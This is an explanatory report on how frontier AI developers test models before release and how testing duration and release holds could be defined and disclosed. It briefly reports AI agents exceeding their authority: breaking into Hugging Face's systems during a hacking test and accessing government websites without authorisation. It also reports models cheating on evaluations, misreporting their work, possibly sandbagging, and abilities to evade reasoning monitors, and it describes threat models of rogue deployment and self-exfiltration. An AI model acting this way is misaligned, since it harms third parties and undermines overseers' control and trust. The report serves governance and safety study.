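# Disclosure of Pre-Deployment Testing Times and Release Holds by AI Developers

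## How a frontier model is tested and released

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The handful of companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test each new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before offering it to customers. Sometimes a company delays, limits or cancels a release because of the test results or doubts about the safeguards. The companies publish a good deal about what the tests found, but seldom how long the testing took or how often they held back a launch. Whether they should disclose this is an open question in AI governance.

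AI developers all follow roughly the same stages from training to release, though the stages overlap and a developer may repeat one.

| Stage | Who does it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's researchers | Saved versions of the model, internal records |
| Internal tests | The developer's safety and security staff | Test results, later summarised in public |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own employees, as users | Usage and monitoring logs |
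| External evaluation | Outside organisations, by arrangement with the developer | Findings for the developer, often a published summary |
| Release decision | The developer | An internal decision, with public reasons if the developer gives them |
| Restricted release | The developer and selected users | Access rules, announcements |
| General release | The developer | A system card |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is easy to follow through these stages because OpenAI published several accounts of it along the way.

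### Training and checkpoints

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data, then shapes its behaviour in a second phase, often called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. OpenAI used RL to train Astra to reason at length before it answers.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, "snapshots". Developers also make variants for testing. The most important is the "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. Testers want it because an ordinary model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done.

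A test result applies to the version tested, and is evidence about the released model only to the extent that the two are alike. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's usual practice of evaluating several checkpoints during training, then judging risk based on the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. Experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical weapons mostly used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. Anthropic considered that checkpoint representative, but suspected that some of its weaknesses were worse than the final model's, so it slightly lowered its confidence.

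### Tests and use inside the company

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could provide real help in causing a catastrophe. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, and one way to reach Critical is to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

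Testers cannot run the real event as an experiment, so they rely on proxies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test of 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. Thirty-six virologists had averaged 22.1% on it. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra scored 55.78%. On another test, of hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down, Astra scored 63.33%, below the warning line of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 90%, above the line.

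One test can also create the need for another. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company therefore built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did well on that set, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. A developer cannot predict with much confidence how long such testing will take.

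Other tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, illegitimate target in the surrounding test system. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, while Astra made none. OpenAI warns that this result is limited evidence about Astra's behavior in other settings.

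Some of the evidence comes from everyday use rather than set tests. Anthropic assesses whether a model could replace its research staff, and for Mythos 5.1 the most important evidence was that employees had used the model heavily in their daily work before release and had not found it close to replacing them. Using a model inside the company that built it, before or without release, is called internal deployment. It is both a stage of testing and ordinary productive use, so it is hard to say when testing ends and ordinary use begins.

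Companies have also begun to require checks before internal use. OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations for Astra, meaning tests that can stop internal use from going ahead. These were followed by a period of restricted deployment before wider staff use of the model as a coding agent. The system card for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on Anthropic's alignment assessment before internal deployment.

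### External evaluators and the question of access

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies what AI agents can do on their own, and SecureBio, which works on biological risk. Others are companies, or public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They bring specialist knowledge and have no product to launch. Anthropic ran most of the Fable and Mythos 5.1 tests itself, but says that outside testers' input informs both its judgement of the risk and its launch decisions.

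For Astra, SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two versions with safeguards. The security firm Irregular took part in the cyber tests. AISI examined how easily a human or another model could monitor Astra's reasoning, and found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring. But AISI did not finish its tests of Astra acting as an agent, and OpenAI published AISI's caveat that a "limited amount of testing time" had limited the depth of the analysis. AISI also reported a problem that more time would not have fixed. Summaries of Astra's reasoning, which AISI needed for some of its work, were missing in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks.

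Outside evaluators accept limits on their testing because they depend on the developer for access before release. At that stage, a model usually exists only on computers that the developer controls, and outsiders cannot buy access to it. The developer has to open an account for the evaluator, choose the checkpoint, and decide whether to switch off the safeguards and how much of the model's reasoning to show. Unless an outside rule requires the developer to do this, it can refuse or agree late. Access is easier after release, and METR sometimes tests public models without involving the developer, but by then the results cannot affect the launch.

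METR takes no payment for its evaluations of new models, but it still depends on developers for access. It wants evaluators to have formal arrangements and commitments on access. In December 2025, its website still read, "We do not yet have such arrangements." Voluntary access can still be extensive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a METR researcher who, with Anthropic's permission, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

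### The decision, the release and the system card

The developer then decides whether to release the model, and in Astra's case the tests changed the plan. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that after several days of internal evaluations the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and judged the new safeguards sufficient under its framework. OpenAI wrote the framework, ran most of the tests and made the decision. This arrangement is normal in the industry and is a large part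 of why outsiders ask for more disclosure.

Developers can release a model in stages. A restricted release is limited to selected users or withholds some capabilities, while a general release is open to any customer. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Anthropic released one model under two names. Any customer can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in some fields, goes to vetted people and organisations. The release date of such a model is ambiguous unless one also specifies who got access and with which capabilities and safeguards.

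The main public record of this process is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers usually publish it on the day of release. The card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers weapons, hacking and alignment, among other topics, but its table of contents has no heading for the dates or length of testing. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule. Each report covers all of the company's models, and the public version omits sensitive parts.

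A system card is the developer's own account, and it can change after release. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three dates in September 2026, and one of these revisions corrected health-test scores from a misconfigured evaluation. OpenAI deserves credit for logging the changes, but anyone comparing cards has to note which version they read.

### Harm before release

In January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that it is a mistake to treat release as the moment of danger, as this process does, because a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Crash tests before sale work for cars because the main risk of a car falls on whoever buys and uses it. METR described three ways an AI model could cause harm before release. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Employees could misuse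 the model. The model, working as an agent, could also pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers.

A developer can withdraw a model from the public to end misuse by customers, and it can stop internal use to end the risks of that use. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, even if all further training stops.

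METR wanted developers to keep testing models before release, which it called "likely a necessary measure", and to start testing earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to secure the model weights, monitor internal use, and publish how they make such decisions. It argued that a company developing a model in secret exposes the public to risks without the public's knowledge or consent, but conceded that transparency sometimes reduces security.

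When METR published this argument in 2025, it rested largely on reasoning about what could happen. In July 2026 testing itself caused harm when OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI accepted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. Earlier in the year, METR had studied agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. The conclusion is tentative and the exercise was a pilot, but it is a finding about models in actual use, which METR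 did not have in 2025.

A developer could disclose that it tested a model for two months before release, even though its staff had already been using the model for most of that time. It could also delay a release while continuing to use the model internally, in which case the delay would protect only customers.

### The two facts at issue

The dispute about disclosure is recent. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported testers' complaints that OpenAI was giving them much less time than before. In 2026 developers announced several pauses, delays and cancelled releases. Outsiders had no regular record they could use to judge the complaints or the announcements.

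This report concerns how long developers test a model before releasing it and how often they hold a release back. Both can be hard to measure, and Astra is an example. Twenty-seven days passed between OpenAI's announcement on 7 August and the system card, but some testing took place before the announcement, outside evaluators had their own periods of access, and OpenAI spent part of the summer securing its training systems after the Hugging Face attack. Depending on what one counts, the testing time could be shorter or longer than 27 days, and the delay could be one hold or several. The first question is therefore what to measure, followed by whether developers should publish it and, if they do, how outsiders could verify it.

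## What "testing duration" can mean

A developer that says it tested a model for four weeks could be counting from the day outsiders first got access, from the day its own staff fixed the final version, or from some other point. At least five measures are possible, and they give different answers for the same model:

- access window: the calendar time between an external evaluator's first access to a model and the end of that access, or the release if that comes sooner
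- active testing time: the part of the access window in which the evaluator was preparing, running or analysing tests
- time from final version to release: the interval between the day the developer fixes the version it will release and the day it releases it
- person-hours: the working hours that people put into the tests
- compute: the computing power that went into running the model on the tests

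Most published figures are either access windows or an evaluator's own statement of how long it worked. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects many of them. The compilation should be used with some care because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. The compiler made spot checks and corrections, and asks readers to consult the original sources.

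### Access and active testing

An access window is the easiest of the five to report and check because it needs only two dates, which the developer and the evaluator should both have on record. It sets an upper limit on how long an outside evaluator could have worked on a model before release.

An evaluator may not be able to make full use of that time. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. According to its published log, METR first got access on 4 November and sent OpenAI a list of questions the next day. OpenAI answered the most critical ones on 10 November, six days into the ten-day period between first access and METR's preliminary report. METR could run tests in the meantime, but it based its assessment partly on those answers.

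Readers also can't tell from the length of the testing window what kind of access the evaluator had. METR said its work on OpenAI's o3 took three weeks, and gave the same length for GPT-5 a few months later. But Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that greater access, along with better evaluation methods, had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". For GPT-5, METR used an AI monitor to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

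A developer could report a longer window by opening access early, even if testers had only an unfinished model or a tight cap on queries.

Active testing time is closer to what most people would call "testing", and it can be much shorter than the window. For Claude Opus 4.5, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a one-week window, which according to miclchen included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Only the evaluator knows which days it worked, and it has to decide what counts as work. For example, an automated test may run all weekend with nobody watching, and writing up the results may take longer than producing them. An evaluator could truthfully count everything from its first test to its last, which would inflate the figure.

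The Codex-Max log shows that a round figure can suggest much more time with the relevant version than the evaluator had. METR says its evaluation took place over two weeks. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. All the results in METR's report date from after that notice, except those clearly labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after the notice. It had used the earlier days to set up its tests and try an early checkpoint.

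### From final version to release

An evaluator can spend its whole access window on a version that is never released to the public. The system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) says OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, but METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. The time from final version to release avoids this problem because it is the longest that anyone, including the developer's own staff, could have tested the released version beforehand.

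Measuring testing duration from a model's final version to its release leaves out all earlier testing, which may be most of the work. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) ran automated tests for severe risks throughout training and on early versions, then made a final sweep on the launched model. This measure would cover only the final sweep.

Testing duration also depends on when a model counts as "final". A developer can fix a model's weights and still change the filters around it or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with each conversation). The GPT-4.5 system card says the model's performance in production may vary slightly with such changes.

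A developer can easily lengthen this interval by declaring a version final and leaving it idle until the marketing is ready. A rule that rewarded long intervals could also do harm. Fixing a safety flaw found in the last week before release would produce a new final version and restart the interval, so the developer would have a reason to leave the flaw alone or fix it outside the model.

### Labour and compute

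Calendar measures count a week's work by one person the same as a week's work by twenty, while person-hours distinguish them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) assumes constant staffing, so that longer access means more expert hours. That is a fair simplification for comparing short and long access windows in general, but it is less safe for comparing two actual evaluations, where one team may be several times the size of the other.

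Hours of different kinds of work are also hard to add up. AI Lab Watch, a blog about the safety practices of AI companies, gives rough figures for two common kinds. In external red-teaming, several subject experts each probe a model freely for about 10 hours. In external model evaluation, a specialist team runs a set of fairly standardised tests that took it about 10,000 hours to build. Fifty red-teamers would therefore spend about 500 hours, a twentieth of the time spent building the tests. If the evaluator includes those 10,000 hours, it can count them again for every later model, but leaving them out makes a well-prepared team appear to have done very little work.

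A developer could also raise its total testing hours by counting people who were not looking for dangers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses of the model before release. If each had spent ten hours on it, the total would be about 2,000 hours, perhaps with no tests of dangerous capabilities.

Compute matters because a model may fail a task that it could complete with more. METR measures compute in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, the highest budget it had ever used, and made 385 attempts on its two main sets of tasks. The attempts could therefore have used at most about 12 billion tokens in total, but tokens beyond 5 million per attempt brought only a modest benefit. The budget was large partly because OpenAI's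 interface lacked a setting that METR's agent software normally used, so the software needed more tokens for each action. METR warns that comparing token use directly between models can mislead. A high figure could come from an inefficient set-up or from repeatedly running the same easy tests.

Compute cannot replace judgement about the results either. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. Using more tokens would not have removed the need for someone to read the attempts and decide how to treat them.

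### GPT-5 by the calendar

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows how the measures can differ. According to miclchen's timeline, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

These periods include the first day but not the last, so the day of release does not count as a day of testing before release. Business days are Mondays to Fridays, excluding public holidays, and no US federal holiday fell in these four weeks.

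| Period | Calendar days | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| First access to release (10 July to 7 August) | 28 | 20 |
| First access to preliminary results (10 July to 1 August) | 22 | 16 |
| Preliminary results to release (1 August to 7 August) | 6 | 4 |

METR says its evaluation lasted three weeks, which fits the 22 days that passed before its preliminary results. If it meant three working weeks, that is 15 business days.

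The choice of measure matters because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5's access window was exactly 20 business days, but its active testing time was four or five days shorter.

Even the figure of 20 business days depends on counting conventions and an assumption about access. Excluding both the day of first access and the day of release gives 19, and including both gives 21. A Belgian calendar also gives 19, because Belgium's national holiday fell on Monday 21 July. The figure of 20 assumes that METR kept its access until the release, which miclchen notes is unclear from public information. If access ended with the preliminary results, the window was only 16 business days.

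The timeline has no date for the final version of GPT-5, so it doesn't show the time from final version to release. The last six days are the time OpenAI had to act on METR's preliminary findings before the launch, not the time since the final version. The timeline also doesn't give hours or compute. OpenAI could truthfully have described METR's part in the testing as 28 days, three weeks or 16 business days, and a reader who saw only one of these figures could not work out the others.

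### Published access windows

The table below gives the periods that developers or evaluators have published for other models. The rows before 2025 are included as history and are little evidence of present practice. Figures with miclchen in the last column come from the compilation, which mostly quotes system cards and METR's reports. It matches the original documents on GPT-4.5, the 15 days for o3 and the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo Research, which appears in one row, tests models for deception and scheming.

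| Model and release | Evaluator | Published period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | | | |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began in August 2022; length of access not stated | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | Early March to late June, about 2.5 months of it before launch | miclchen |
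| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September, 6 days (o1-mini from 28 August, 12 days) | miclchen |
| 2025 onwards | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | OpenAI; miclchen |
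| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July, at most 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | From 22 September, at most 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 November to a preliminary report on 14 November; "two weeks" overall | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
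| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint on 24 January; length of access not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, 8 days, with two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | No dates or length in METR's report of 26 June | METR |

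The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. Or METR may have included work it did after its access ended. Neither statement includes a rule for counting the time, so both explanations are guesses.

Other rows use different counting rules, and the differences are not noted. The 6 days for o1-preview leave out one end of the period from 3 to 9 September, while the 8 days for GPT-5.5 include both 2 and 9 April. Counted the same way, the two windows differ by one day, not two. An error of one day is small, but most of these windows are only about a week long. Weekends also matter. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and a second on the following Monday. Apollo, which gave no formal assessment in the end, has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and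 the launch.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the kinds of access METR had well, including access to the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning, but gives no dates. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. That alone doesn't explain the missing dates, because the Codex-Max report went through the same kind of review and was published with its log intact.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026. Publication dates like this don't show how long testing lasted. METR's report on GPT-4o, for example, came out almost three months after the launch. The 27 days between OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra and the model's system card don't show how long testers had access, either. AISI's caveat about limited time gives no number, so it can't be used to compare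 models.

The most comparable rows are for METR's work on OpenAI models. METR had 6 days with o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5, 15 or more with o3 and up to 28 with GPT-5. It then had 10 days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before issuing a preliminary report. So METR's time was growing in the first half of 2025, when other testers were complaining that OpenAI had cut theirs. The complaints could still be right, because METR is only one evaluator and GPT-4o's red-teamers had about ten weeks before launch in 2024.

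The table cannot show an industry-wide trend because it includes only models with a published testing period. miclchen warns that the entries may not be representative. Models that outsiders tested for an undisclosed period are missing, whether the testers had two days or three months. Nearly all the rows concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Google appears once, with a vague phrase, and Meta and xAI do not appear.

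A compilation of published access periods also leaves out models that the evaluator had no access to before release. Of the 15 model evaluation reports on METR's list, three had no company involvement. All three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, and METR had no access to those models before release.

### Hard cases

Every measure of testing duration needs a rule for whether to count evaluators' access to checkpoints earlier than the released one. METR's window for GPT-4.5 was 7 days if any checkpoint counts but, as far as the system card shows, zero if only the released version does.

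According to the Codex-Max log, by the time of its preliminary report METR had had some version of the model for ten days and the final version for seven, but had known for only three days that this version was final. A developer can report all of this by giving separate dates for each version. But it cannot easily give outside evaluators a long testing window with the final version. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal in the 20 business days before release, so an evaluator who starts early may be testing something too different from what the public gets. To avoid that, the developer would have to stop changing the model for those four weeks.

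Testing can also continue after launch. GPT-4o's red-teamers kept their access for about six weeks after the release. Counting those weeks would lengthen the testing period from two and a half months to nearly four, though nothing found in them could have influenced the decision to launch. Later work can still be valuable. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew partly on impressions of Claude Opus 4.6 from its public use, which no pre-release test could have supplied. It makes sense to end the pre-release count on the day of release and report later testing separately.

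Measuring testing time before release requires agreement on which day is the release. About 200 partners outside OpenAI used GPT-5.5 early, so on a strict reading a restricted release had already begun. A developer that releases in stages should say at which stage it stops counting testing time.

The assessment of a small update may rely partly on testing of an earlier model. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it treated the model as an incremental improvement on GPT-5 and relied partly on its earlier assessment. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model running with more computing power per answer, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. OpenAI could report Pro's testing duration as the whole testing period for GPT-5.5, or as only the time spent on the separate tests.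 Reporting only the new testing and naming the earlier model would prevent double counting.

But somebody still has to decide what counts as a small update. For Codex-Max, METR's test was that capability improved no more than it had from o3 to GPT-5, and that neither the model's architecture nor what it can do in its surroundings changed meaningfully. METR saw that this is somewhat circular, because evaluators have to measure a model's capabilities before they can call the update small. It planned to define small updates in future by what goes into them, such as development time or computing power.

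Duration is hardest to define for internal testing, because it has no clear start. The developer always has access to its own model, so an access window can't be used to measure how long it tested. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 throughout training. It was already using a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 internally, and drew on some of that everyday use in its tests for misbehaviour. A developer could therefore truthfully claim months of testing even if it had spent only a few days testing the version it released.

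For internal tests, the useful starting point is the day the developer fixed the final version, together with a list of the tests it ran on that version and their dates. For GPT-4.5, that would mean publishing the date OpenAI settled on the launched model and the dates of its final automated sweep.

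## What counts as a release hold

A release hold is a difference between what a developer planned to do and what it did. Outsiders usually see only what it did, so a hold is harder to establish than the length of testing, which anyone can work out from the right dates.

A release hold is a decision to release a model later than planned, only in part, or not at all. A full record of one has five parts:

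- planned date: the launch date on record before the developer changed its mind
- decision: what the developer decided, and on what day
- reason: the test result, missing safeguard, shortage or business consideration behind the decision
- scope: the model, users and capabilities that the decision covers
- end condition: what has to happen before the release can go ahead

A release hold requires a planned release date, a decision to postpone it, and a condition for ending the postponement. A model released in June is late only if someone had planned to release it earlier. A launch can also slip without anyone deciding to postpone it, for instance when training takes three weeks longer than expected and there is no finished model to release. The end condition distinguishes a hold from a cancellation.

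News reports use "delay" and "pause" for at least five kinds of decision:

- postponed launch: the developer moves the launch to a later date, or makes it wait for some condition
- cancelled launch: the developer decides that this model will not come out
- restricted release: the developer releases the model to fewer users than planned, or with fewer capabilities
- limit on internal deployment: the developer stops its own staff from using the model, or allows only some uses
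- delay to training: the developer starts training later than planned, or interrupts it

Postponed launches, cancelled launches and restricted releases count as release holds. Limits on internal deployment and delays to training do not, although they may improve safety as much or more. A postponed launch prevents only misuse by customers, while a limit on internal deployment addresses use by staff, and a delay to training means that for a while there is no new model to steal or misuse. Adding up the weeks of all these would combine measures against different dangers.

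A training delay often postpones the launch too. The developer should then record the new launch date and give the training delay as the cause. It should not also count the postponement as a release hold, because that would count one decision twice.

Restricted releases are hard to classify because many were planned that way from the start. Limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers was a hold only if Anthropic had meant to offer the model to everyone and changed its mind after testing. A developer that plans cautiously will therefore have fewer holds on its record than one that plans wide releases and then restricts them, so the number of holds does not measure caution.

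### Three holds at OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that people should expect the model "later this summer but not June", because the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. On 11 July he wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said he did not know how long that would take, and that nobody can take weights back once they are public. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August.

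This case has all five parts, and the public learned of both decisions as OpenAI made them. It counts as either one late launch or two decisions to postpone, and Altman gave safety as the reason only for the July decision. The launch came about three weeks after the planned July date but at least five weeks after the planned June date. A record that kept only the latest planned date would omit the June postponement.

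GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify because OpenAI made several kinds of decision about it within a month. OpenAI paused some internal activities after its 7 August announcement. On 18 August it attributed its new caution to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on the largest run were both delays to training.

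OpenAI also held back the release. The delay it acknowledged on 1 September was a postponed launch, and the limits it then placed on Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions made it a restricted release. OpenAI disclosed both in its own posts, along with the reason and the condition for going ahead, which was that the safeguards be sufficient under the company's framework. Calculating the length of the postponement would also require the launch date OpenAI had in mind before August.

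The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was planned for public release sometime in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it in a statement from its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain.

News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company had chosen not to release the model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, a report for the Associated Press, called the decision a delay. Both quote Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and Jain gave no new date, so the statement fits either reading. The launch will have been postponed if OpenAI later releases GPT-6.1, and cancelled if it moves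 on to another version. OpenAI could also train the same model further and release it under a new number, and someone would then have to decide whether that was still the launch planned for October. For now, the sensible entry is an open hold, with its type added later.

Jain's reason doesn't fit neatly under "safety" either. The model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them. Jain described a trade-off with laziness. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, but a model that persists when it meets obstacles is also more likely to go beyond its instructions. An agent that exceeds its authority is both dangerous and a bad product, and OpenAI might have held it back for the second reason alone.

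A few days before this decision, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That pause delayed training with no set end, whereas this decision kept a particular model from customers, a difference that a reader of that week's headlines could easily miss.

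### Holds disclosed afterwards

Outsiders learned the dates of one of the longest known holds from an argument on social media. In October 2026 a critic, Nathan Calvin, published a list of actions by Anthropic that he thought were inconsistent with its claims about safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of choices that had disadvantaged the company. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his list included holding Mythos back for four months for safety.

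Anthropic's stated reason was that its safeguards against hacking were not ready for a model of that ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. It gave access only to a few partners, for work on cyber defence, until the safeguards were in place in June. Under the definition, this was a restricted release with a clear scope and end condition.

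The planned release date is uncertain. 凤凰网 reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February. A Russian report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), says he described February as the original release date. If the release was planned for February, the hold lasted four months. But if the model merely existed by then, part of those four months went to testing and preparation that any launch would have needed. If that work took six weeks, for example, the hold lasted about two and a half months. "Mythos-level" is also imprecise, since the model released to the public in June could have been a later version than the one that existed in February.

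Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disclosed a hold in a similar way. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported his remarks in mid-September, when other executives were calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Zuckerberg implied that a slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His remarks give the type of hold and the reason for it, but an entry in a count of holds would also need the planned release date and the date Meta decided to wait.

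Amodei and Zuckerberg each mentioned a hold when it helped their side of a dispute. Both descriptions may well be accurate, but a list built from such remarks will include only the holds that executives found useful to mention.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

The hardest case so far is Amodei's (2026) essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announces several decisions at once. It presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards the legislation he proposes. Four of these measures delay or limit something.

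| Measure | Type | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A later start to pre-training of the next model, in January instead of November | Delay to training | In January, after at least six weeks, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| A pause on general release of new frontier models | Postponed launches | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers are good enough |
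| A limit on the use of one frontier model by staff | Limit on internal deployment | No date given; Anthropic used the time for more testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
| A wait before using a new frontier model in research on future models | Limit on internal deployment | 14 days after training |

Only the pause on general release counts as a release hold. Pre-training is the first phase of training, before post-training. Misuse classifiers are filters that detect dangerous requests or answers.

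The reasons differ too. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the extra time before pre-training to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic paused releases, by contrast, because it had found a fault. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay, in which Amodei explains that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that the pause had pushed back "some model launches".

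Johnson, writing for the news site CyberScoop, treats these measures as one, reporting that Anthropic is delaying the public release of its latest model, and limiting its use by staff, for six more weeks of work on safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, likewise describes the later start to training as a pause in the release of the next model. A reader of either article could expect a finished model to reach customers in January, when Anthropic plans to begin training one. The six-week delay applies to that model, which does not yet exist, and the pause on finished models has no stated length.

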